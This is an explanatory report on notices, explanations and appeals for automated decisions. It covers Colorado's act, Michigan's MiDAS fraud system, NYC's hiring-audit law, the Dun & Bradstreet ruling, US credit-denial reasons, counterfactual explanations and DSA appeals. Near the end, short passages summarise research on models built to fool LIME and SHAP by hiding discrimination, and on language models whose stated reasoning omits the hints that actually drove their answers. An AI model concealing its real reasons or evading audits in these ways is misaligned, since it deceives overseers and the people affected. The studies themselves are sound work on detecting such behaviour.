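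These notices cover the conversation, but the decision may happen elsewhere. A bank's chatbot could announce that it is an AI system, ask a loan applicant for her income and pass the figure to separate scoring software. She would know she had talked to a machine but might still assume that an officer decided on the loan.

### Notice after a decision

Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, a company has 30 days after an adverse outcome to explain in plain language what was decided and what part the system played. It must also tell the person how to correct data or ask for human review, and give simple instructions for requesting further details, such as the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of data used. The company may withhold trade secrets, but must tell the person if it does.

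Federal credit law in the United States already requires lenders to send notices of refusal. Colorado lets lenders combine its notice with the federal one if the federal notice also meets the state's requirements. Meeting them could take as little as adding a short statement that a system influenced the decision and directions for using the new rights. This spares the applicant a second letter, but the statement could easily end up at the bottom of a long form.

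The August 2026 draft of Colorado's detailed rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), suggests what a regulator might expect of such a letter. Companies would have had to send it through two channels, such as email and post, if they had two, and use at least 12-point type on paper. They would also have had to describe the roles of the system and any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. According to Ogletree (2026), the notice would also have needed a direct link to the request form and either a postal address or a toll-free number. The department revised this draft in October and adopted final rules in November, so companies can't treat the draft's details as binding.

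Thirty days may be too long for an applicant who is buying a flat. A company could avoid the delay at little cost by sending the notice with the refusal, since its software already has the information.

Other laws require notice for particular kinds of decision, as SB 947 does for discipline and dismissal. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when an online platform restricts a user's posts, payments or account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. According to Mondaq, the platform must disclose any role automation played, even if a person was also involved. The GDPR does not generally require a notice with each decision, so someone who missed the privacy notice has to ask whether a system was involved.

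### MiDAS and the cost of a missed notice

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The state hoped to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS also searched six years of earlier claims, so accusations reached back as far as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The state later acknowledged that the system had automatically imposed large fines and penalties and that nobody had double-checked its conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

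The accused had a right to appeal, but many didn't learn of the accusation in time. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people could not file timely appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Someone who had found work years earlier had little reason to expect a message from the unemployment agency and may well have moved since.

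Once the deadline passed, the accusation stood. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a system acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. In Michigan, the claimants themselves held the veto, and the agency hadn't made sure they knew about it.

The usual error rate quoted for MiDAS is 93 per cent, but reports differ on what it measures. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applied it to an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. InsuranceNewsNet applied it only to findings that no human had reviewed, and reported that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 of about 50,000 findings as false. The narrower reading fits the numbers better, since 93 per cent of 50,000 would be 46,500. Later accounts put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Open Minds also gives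 a figure of 92 per cent, but it covers only fraud findings that people appealed, of which 8 per cent were upheld.

Two settlements followed. In 2017 the state settled a lawsuit brought on behalf of a trade union, a legal centre and several of the accused. David Blanchard, a lawyer in the case, told Michigan Public that the agreement included safeguards to ensure that claimants were told of accusations and had time to respond. According to InsuranceNewsNet, he expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to have fraud findings reversed.

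The State of Michigan (2022) then announced a $20 million settlement of a class action over the seizure of property without due process, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, the settlement covered only people who lost wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015. It therefore paid nothing to anyone whose money the state seized only in the system's first 17 months.

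Better wording alone wouldn't have prevented these losses. The agency could have confirmed that each message arrived, tried another channel when nobody answered, and had an employee review the file before taking money because someone hadn't replied. Colorado's August draft had a similar weakness, because it counted a notice as given once the company sent it to the person's last known address.

Colorado's act excludes fraud prevention, so it probably wouldn't cover a system like MiDAS. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) also reports that the state's law department considers state and local governments to be outside the act.

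### Looking for notices in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 has required notices about hiring software since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Candidates should get the notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. The law doesn't generally require employers to offer another form of assessment, so many candidates can only choose whether to apply.

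*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for the audits and notices by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and invited employers to correct mistakes. The final count was audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

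The 95 per cent of employers may not all have broken the law, because some may not have used hiring software at all. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets that test. Two firms using the same software can reach different conclusions, and candidates cannot check either one.

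Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside a firm that gives no notice can tell whether the law required one.

The method had other limits. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell students, mostly for professional jobs, and the students searched within months of the law taking effect. Still, the study shows that a job seeker could find little, whatever the reason.

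The New York State comptroller later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, and that applicants are often unaware that such tools screen them. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's article, the department had received two complaints in two years and had found one problem among 32 companies where the state's auditors found at least 17.

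Those two complaints are weak evidence of how well employers behaved, because the city relied on candidates to report employers that hadn't sent notices, and a candidate who gets no notice usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements.

*Null Compliance* proposes that the law should cover any system that produces a score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers should file their audits in a common repository. This would make gaps easier to find. Some employers whose staff barely look at the score would also have to send notices, so candidates would have more messages to read. The broader coverage still seems worthwhile, because a regulator can check what software produces far more easily than how much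 a manager relied on it.

### Whether people read and understand notices

Most of the students in the New York study found the search hard, even though they had training and knew what they were looking for. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers had put the material in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and PDF files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 per cent of the records that students took for possible audit reports were audit reports. Some apparent notices were statements that the company did not use such tools.

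The documents were also little help to job seekers who found them. The 18 employers had published 13 different audit reports, and the researchers judged that none explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. The reports consisted mainly of tables of impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. They didn't have to explain that a lower ratio points to more discrimination. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the system used.

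Research on other kinds of disclosure suggests that the problem goes beyond New York. *Null Compliance* reviews studies of warning labels, nutrition labels and privacy policies and concludes that disclosure helps only some people in some circumstances. McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policies a person encounters would take hundreds of hours a year. Disclosure can even backfire, as in a field experiment by Leibbrandt and List in which equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements reduced applications from minority candidates. None of these studies tested a letter about an automated refusal, which people may read more closely because it concerns something they have just lost.

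A common response is to layer the information, with a few sentences first and the detail behind a link or a request. Colorado's notices work this way. A short top layer takes less time to read, but each further layer is another page to find, and the New York students often failed to reach what they wanted within half an hour. The facts a person needs to act therefore belong in the top layer, and details such as the software's version number can go in a later one.

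Another way to get people's attention is to send a notice with the refusal. The applicant then has a reason to read it, whereas a privacy notice reaches her while she is trying to finish a form. But a notice sent with a refusal comes too late for her to opt out or correct her file before the decision, so it can't replace the earlier warning.

### A model notice

The following example notice is for the applicant whose credit file wrongly shows a missed payment. It starts with the decision, the system's role and the disputed fact, and the time limit runs from the day she reads it. No law prescribes this wording, and a real bank would have to adapt it to the applicable law.

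> We have refused your loan application. A computer system made this decision on 4 May, and no member of our staff has looked at your application. The main reason is your credit score. Your credit file, which we got from Example Credit Bureau, shows that you missed a store card payment in January, and this took your score below our minimum. If you think this is wrong, you can call 0800 000 000 or reply to this message. You can send us proof of the payment, such as a bank statement, ask for a copy of the information we used, or ask a member of staff to look at your application again. They can change the decision. You have 30 days from the day you read this message. If you need an answer sooner, for example because you are buying a home, please tell us the date. We will also send this message by post, and you can call the same number to get it in another language or in large print.

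## Explaining a decision to the person it concerns

An explanation is information given to a person about how data led to a decision that concerns them. The model notice identifies the missed payment that took the loan applicant's score below the bank's minimum. She can check that entry against her own bank statement, which she couldn't do if the notice mentioned only her score. She might use an explanation to get a loan next time or to show that this refusal was a mistake, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with the other.

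### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The main European authority on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer, whom the court called CK, because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak.

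The bureau gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this didn't let her understand how the bureau had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, concluded that the bureau had done enough, although the bureau had disclosed nothing more. CK then went to a Vienna court, which found signs that the bureau's information was false. The score the bureau had given her indicated very good credit, while its actual assessment was that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

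An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the bureau should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the bureau should also list scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU judges read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. They reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Because the explanation must cover what was actually applied, the bureau in CK's case must now explain why its real assessment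 differed from the one it described to her.

Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. An institution has this duty even if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the bank might tell the loan applicant that it would have approved her loan if her file had shown no missed payment.

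If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, calls the ruling a first step, because consumers still can't demand the weights directly.

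A regulator or judge who sees the formula can at least check whether the company's explanation matches it, which CK could not do. But somebody has to bring a case first, and more than five years passed between the Austrian decision and the EU judgment. The right to an explanation is also limited to solely automated decisions, although since the SCHUFA ruling a credit bureau's score can count as one even if a lender's staff handle the application.

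### The Dutch draft guidelines

The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on these explanations in April 2026 and accepted comments until 26 May. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises the draft, which may differ from the final version.

The draft distinguishes general explanations from specific ones. An organisation should always offer a general explanation, usually before it decides, for instance when an applicant fills in a form. It covers the categories of personal data the organisation may use and how much each factor counts overall. A specific explanation concerns a decision about one person and includes the data used, the weight of each factor in that case, any intermediate scores or categories, and how the data relate to the outcome.

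Organisations should give people a specific explanation of a decision on request. A loan applicant would learn from a general explanation that missed payments count heavily, but not that her own file contains one. However, she would have to suspect a problem before asking for the information that reveals it.

The draft also recommends explaining a decision in two layers. A short overview covers the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data, and links to a fuller personal explanation. Citing an Amsterdam court ruling, the authority advises against words such as "may", "could" and "possibly". A bank should therefore write "we counted one missed payment" rather than "we may consider your payment history".

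An organisation can limit an explanation to protect trade secrets or stop people from gaming the system, but it has to identify a concrete interest, not just a general worry. It also has to tell the person that the explanation is incomplete and why. It can usually still describe what an algorithm does without disclosing the algorithm itself.

For complex models, the authority discusses factor weights and comparisons that show how the data would have to change for the result to differ, and warns that organisations may need to supplement them. Language models are especially hard to explain. A bank can list the three or four inputs to a scoring rule, but a language model that reads a job application processes every word using billions of internal numbers, none of which stands for a reason such as "too little experience". The employer could remove passages and see whether the result changes,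 but its explanation would then describe those tests rather than reasons read from the model. The draft recommends planning for explanation when designing a system. Following this advice could mean not using a language model for decisions that an organisation must explain.

Some organisations fall well short of this standard. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the same regulator examined 29 debt collection agencies and found that some of their decisions were fully automated. Agencies used algorithms to search public registers and social media and to estimate the chance of recovering a debt. The regulator told them to explain clearly to debtors how they use algorithms, and said that agencies often don't know which rules apply. An agency that doesn't realise it is making automated decisions is unlikely to have an explanation ready. The industry association said it couldn't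 yet judge whether the sample reflected its members' practice.

### Rights that apply when staff are involved

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if they aren't solely automated, with an exception for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

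An applicant could use the right in Article 86 of the AI Act even if a loan officer read her whole file, but she might learn less than under the GDPR. For example, "We used a credit score, and an officer considered it together with your income" describes the system's role without mentioning the missed payment. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and it is unlikely to help many people before the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

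Borrowers have a more specific right under Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision. According to the commentary on the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the judgment is also relevant to these assessments.

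### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether an officer or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to state the principal reasons specifically, so telling an applicant only that she failed to reach the minimum score is not enough. The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the text quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

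The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender might therefore write "delinquent past or present credit obligations", a phrase from the sample form, without identifying the account or the month. An applicant who paid on time may not know what this refers to. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute it. She has to make a separate request for the report to find the entry.

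The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In May 2022 it warned lenders not to use algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In September 2023 it added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons don't accurately identify why they refused the applicant (CFPB, 2024).

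The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its leadership explained in the withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2025) that the agency would issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it planned to cut back its own enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the notice doesn't dispute any of the documents' conclusions. As of 2 April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn.

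A conflicting report of what happened next comes from *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine. It describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the columnist may have confused the two. A lender should look for the agency's own text before relying on the new circular.

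The statute itself requires specific reasons, so the duty to give them doesn't depend on any circular. The agency also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to the rules on special lending programmes and on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Refused applicants still have a right to reasons, but a federal regulator is now less likely to check their accuracy.

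### Factor weights

To give the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender has to work out how much each item of data contributed to it. Suppose the bank in the loan case uses this rule, with income and the loan measured in units of €10,000:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − loan

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 4. The applicant earns €30,000, has one missed payment on file and wants to borrow €20,000. Her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, so the bank refuses the loan.

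The applicant's missed payment takes away three points and the loan amount takes away two. Her income adds six, so it seems to count in her favour, even though a higher income would have got her the loan. Lenders therefore usually compare each factor with a reference value. If the average applicant earns €40,000, has 0.2 missed payments and asks for €20,000, the average score is 5.4. This applicant scored 4.4 points less. Her missed payment accounts for 2.4 of those points, her income for 2 and the loan amount for none, so the missed payment comes first on the list of reasons.

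If the average applicant earned €45,000 instead, income would account for 3 points and be the first reason given, even though the formula and her file would be the same. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders may compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, so two lenders using the same formula could lawfully put different reasons first for the same applicant.

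Most machine-learning models have no fixed weight for each factor, so software has to estimate how much each factor influenced a decision. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, creates many altered copies of a case and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

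Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (2017) uses an idea from game theory. It starts with a typical case, adds the person's actual data one factor at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. Because the order can affect the result, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Three factors can be added in six orders, but ten can be added in more than 3.6 million, so the software usually approximates the average.

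### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to come out otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way to compute one in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Their software looks for the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result, by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

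The symbols mean the following:

- x is the person's actual data, here an income of 3, one missed payment and a loan of 2.
- x′ is an altered version of the data that the software tries out.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data.
- y′ is the desired output, here a score of 4.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the altered data.
- λ is a positive number that determines how much missing the target counts compared with distance.

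The squared term is zero when the altered data score exactly 4, and the distance grows as the altered data differ more from the applicant's real data. The software finds the x′ with the lowest total, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to 4.

Suppose that only income may change, and that distance is the change in income in units of €10,000. With λ = 1, the total is lowest at an income of €43,750, which gives a score of 3.75. With λ = 10, it is lowest at €44,875, which gives a score of 3.975. The answer approaches €45,000 as λ grows but never reaches it. If the bank told the applicant to aim for €44,875, she could follow its advice and still be refused, so the bank should check the answer against the real cut-off and round up.

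The choice of distance affects the answer much more. If €10,000 of income and one missed payment each count as one unit, removing the missed payment is a change of 1 and earning €15,000 more is a change of 1.5, so the software picks the missed payment. If a missed payment counts as two units, it picks income instead. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that item typically varies, measured by its median absolute deviation. But when most applicants have no missed payments, that measure is zero and can't be used as a divisor. The developer then has to choose another scale, and that choice could determine whether the applicant hears about the false entry.

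Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe why counterfactual explanations became popular. The method takes few resources, works with any model and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. People also find the results easy to follow, since between about five and twelve, children learn to reason about how things might have gone differently. A single counterfactual also reveals far less of a trade secret than the model's formula would.

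### Recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, from contestation, a demand that an institution reconsider a decision because it was wrong or unjustified. The loan rule shows how a computer can treat the two as the same.

| Change | Calculation | Score | What it means for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 − 2 | 1 | Refused |
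| Income rises by €15,000 | 2 × 4.5 − 3 × 1 − 2 | 4 | Recourse |
| Income rises by €10,000 and loan falls by €10,000 | 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 − 1 | 4 | Recourse |
| Missed payment removed | 2 × 3 − 3 × 0 − 2 | 4 | Grounds for contesting, if the record is wrong |
| Loan falls by €10,000 | 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 − 1 | 2 | Still refused |

The applicant's score would rise to 4 if she earned €15,000 more or if the missed payment were removed from her record. She would need a 50 per cent pay rise to earn that much more, but could have the missed payment removed with a bank statement showing that the record is wrong. If the record is correct, she can't undo the missed payment, and it gives her no grounds to contest the refusal.

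*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) describes a method that considers only changes a person can make. The developer marks some items as fixed, such as age, and others as changeable in one direction only, such as a university degree. The software then finds the easiest permitted set of changes that would reverse the decision, or proves that none exists. Before launching a model, a bank could use such proofs to find applicants who would be refused whatever permitted changes they made.

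Marking some facts as fixed makes the advice more realistic, but it can hide a mistake in the applicant's record. A developer would sensibly mark past missed payments as fixed, because nobody can change the past. If a payment was wrongly recorded as missed, the software would recommend a pay rise and leave out the false entry. The applicant might spend a year looking for a better job when she could have had the record corrected. A bank that offers recourse should therefore also state the actual reasons for the refusal, including those the applicant can't change.

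In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera object that many methods treat each item as if a person could change it without affecting the others. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays €15,000 more but has to buy a car to get there, so she needs to borrow €25,000. Her score is 2 × 4.5 − 3 × 1 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the bank refuses her again. To get the loan, she would have needed a job that paid €17,500 more than her old one. Side effects can also help. For instance, if the bank counts savings, a higher salary may also improve the score by letting someone save more.

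Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest action after taking its consequences into account. To do this, the bank needs a causal model of how a change in one part of a person's life affects the others. The bank rarely knows these effects with any confidence, and they differ between people, since an applicant who can walk to her new job, for example, doesn't need a car to get there.

An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs a different kind of information. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data. The applicant's credit file may have dozens of entries, but a counterfactual includes only the one or two that would most easily change the result, and those may be correct.

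A list of the data used is better for finding mistakes, because the applicant can check each line. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU judges treated people's access to their own data, which lets them verify that the data are correct, as a separate part of Article 15. Once the applicant has found a false entry, a counterfactual can show her whether it changed the decision.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant could ask what her score would have been with no missed payments, and the answer of 4 would support her complaint. One reason for the limit is that, if the answers gave exact scores, someone who knew the form of the bank's simple rule could work out all the weights from their own score and three well-chosen questions.

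Some philosophers object that a right to explanation holds software to a higher standard than human institutions, which often explain little about their decisions. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals partly answer this objection because they require so little of the institution. American credit law also answers it, since lenders have long had to give reasons when a loan officer refuses credit. Another objection is that most people lack the statistical knowledge to interpret an explanation, but this is more of a problem for a list of factor weights than for a sentence about a missed payment.

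### Explanations that mislead

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they often came across such disagreements. The data scientists had no agreed way to settle them. An institution can then choose whichever explanation is least likely to provoke a complaint. If the institution fixes its method in advance and records the choice, a regulator can at least check that the institution didn't pick reasons case by case.

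An explanation can also hide discrimination. The expert in CK's case listed date of birth and sex among the data behind her score. Software that recommends only changes a person can make would mention neither, even if the bureau would have given a man with the same finances a higher score. One person's explanation letter can't show how a system treats men and women overall, so someone has to compare many decisions.

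*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows that a developer can deliberately hide discrimination from two methods used to explain a model's decisions. Both methods test a model on altered copies of real cases, and many of the copies look unrealistic. The researchers built models that detected such copies and treated them without discrimination, but discriminated on real cases. The resulting explanations pointed to harmless factors. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing a system's decisions on real records instead of relying on the explanations.

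Honest advice can also become outdated when the bank changes its model. Suppose the applicant gets a better-paid job and returns a year later with an income of €45,000, but the bank has raised its minimum score to 5. It refuses her again, although she did what it advised. In 2021, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a method that looks for steps an applicant can take that are likely to still work if the model changes moderately. If the bank had allowed for the higher minimum, it would have told her to aim for €50,000, which is safer advice but harder to follow. It could instead promise to honour its advice for a year and accept the risk of lending to some people whom its newer model would reject.

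Language models pose another problem because they can produce a fluent explanation for any decision. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested how reliable these explanations are in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They pushed models towards particular answers, for instance by showing them examples in which the correct choice was always A. The models often gave the suggested answer and justified it on other grounds. The researchers read 426 explanations for these biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

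Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These figures don't cover models released since then, which may do better or worse.

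An employer that asks a language model to reject candidates and give reasons can't assume that those reasons explain the rejections. Under the Dun & Bradstreet standard, the employer must describe the procedure actually applied. It could test a stated reason by changing the relevant part of the application and running the model again. If the model rejects a candidate for "lack of management experience" and still rejects her after the employer adds ten years of such experience to her application, the stated reason probably didn't decide the outcome.

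### Experiments on what people do with explanations

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for AI Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with 731 participants. Participants saw a system's inputs and its decisions about either alcohol and driving or chemical safety. Some read counterfactual explanations and others causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". They then predicted the system's decisions or made their own.

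Participants found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but did not predict the system's decisions more accurately with them. Counterfactuals did make participants' own decisions more accurate. A bank that asks customers only whether its letters were helpful would therefore not learn how well they understood its rule.

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. The model had either two or eight inputs, and only some participants could see how it calculated the price.

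Participants who saw the two-input model's calculation predicted its output better. But participants who could see a model's calculation were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as its estimate for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overwhelmed them. Unlike the loan applicant, who knows that she paid on time, the participants had no personal knowledge of the flats.

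The best form of explanation also depends on the kind of mistake it needs to reveal. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues gave more than 160 online workers several kinds of explanation for a system that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Some explanations were better at revealing that the whole model was unfair, and others at revealing that it treated similar people differently. The workers' earlier views about algorithms also influenced how they reacted.

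Experiments more often measure whether people find a decision fair than whether they challenge it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 participants a loan scenario and varied the explanation, the human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

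These are judgments about an imaginary loan. A bank could make its decision seem fairer by sending a clear letter without correcting the false entry, and might even receive fewer complaints as a result. A better test would put an error in each participant's loan file, vary the explanation, and count how many people found the error and asked for a correction.

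## Contesting a decision and getting it changed

Once the loan applicant has found the false entry, she still has to get the bank to change its decision. An appeal is a request for an institution to reconsider a decision. A good procedure also corrects the data behind a wrong decision and makes up for the harm done in the meantime.

### The steps of an appeal

Filing an appeal should take little more than saying what is wrong. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Users can submit disputes free of charge through a short online form, and the centre's *Rules of Procedure* don't require them to complain to the platform first. In Michigan, by contrast, the deadline for appealing against a MiDAS fraud finding often passed before the accused person heard of the finding.

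Penalties for unfounded appeals save reviewers' time, but they may also deter people with good cases. The DSA lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found 1.65 million such suspensions, 1.52 million of them at YouTube.

A wrong decision can harm someone while an appeal is pending. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to offer a hearing before they cut off benefits, so recipients keep their income while they argue their case. The DSA, by contrast, doesn't oblige a platform to reopen a suspended account during an appeal, and Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide. Suspending every decision would be risky where fraud is a real possibility, but a ride-hailing company could let a driver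 keep working and hold back only the disputed fares. A loan applicant needs a quick answer, because suspending a refusal doesn't give her the loan.

A reviewer also needs access to the record. When a TikTok user in Romania disputed the suspension of an account for hate speech, TikTok sent Appeals Centre Europe the post that had caused it. The reviewers found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out their decision. But Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

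If a loan applicant's best evidence is a bank statement the lender has never seen, the appeal form needs a place to attach it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process made it hard for users to explain themselves or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that platforms then corrected their decisions without waiting for a ruling in 35.8 per cent of completed cases. Some of these researchers work for User Rights.

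Somebody then has to decide the case again on the corrected facts. The reviewer needs to be able to disregard the false entry, and a second reviewer outside the institution can help if the first one won't change the decision. More than half of the people in Medicare, the US health programme for older and disabled people, are now covered by private plans known as Medicare Advantage. If one of these insurers rejects an appeal, it must pass the case to an independent reviewer without the patient having to file again.

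The reply to a challenge should address the applicant's evidence. If she is told "Your statement shows that you paid on 9 January, but the payment was due on the 5th", she knows what is in dispute and can decide whether to take it further. If she is told only "We have reviewed your case and our decision stands", she has no basis for deciding. Vague reasons for the original decision cause the same difficulty. GFF (2025), a German civil rights organisation, complained about Facebook's statements of reasons, arguing that users need specific ones to decide whether to challenge a restriction.

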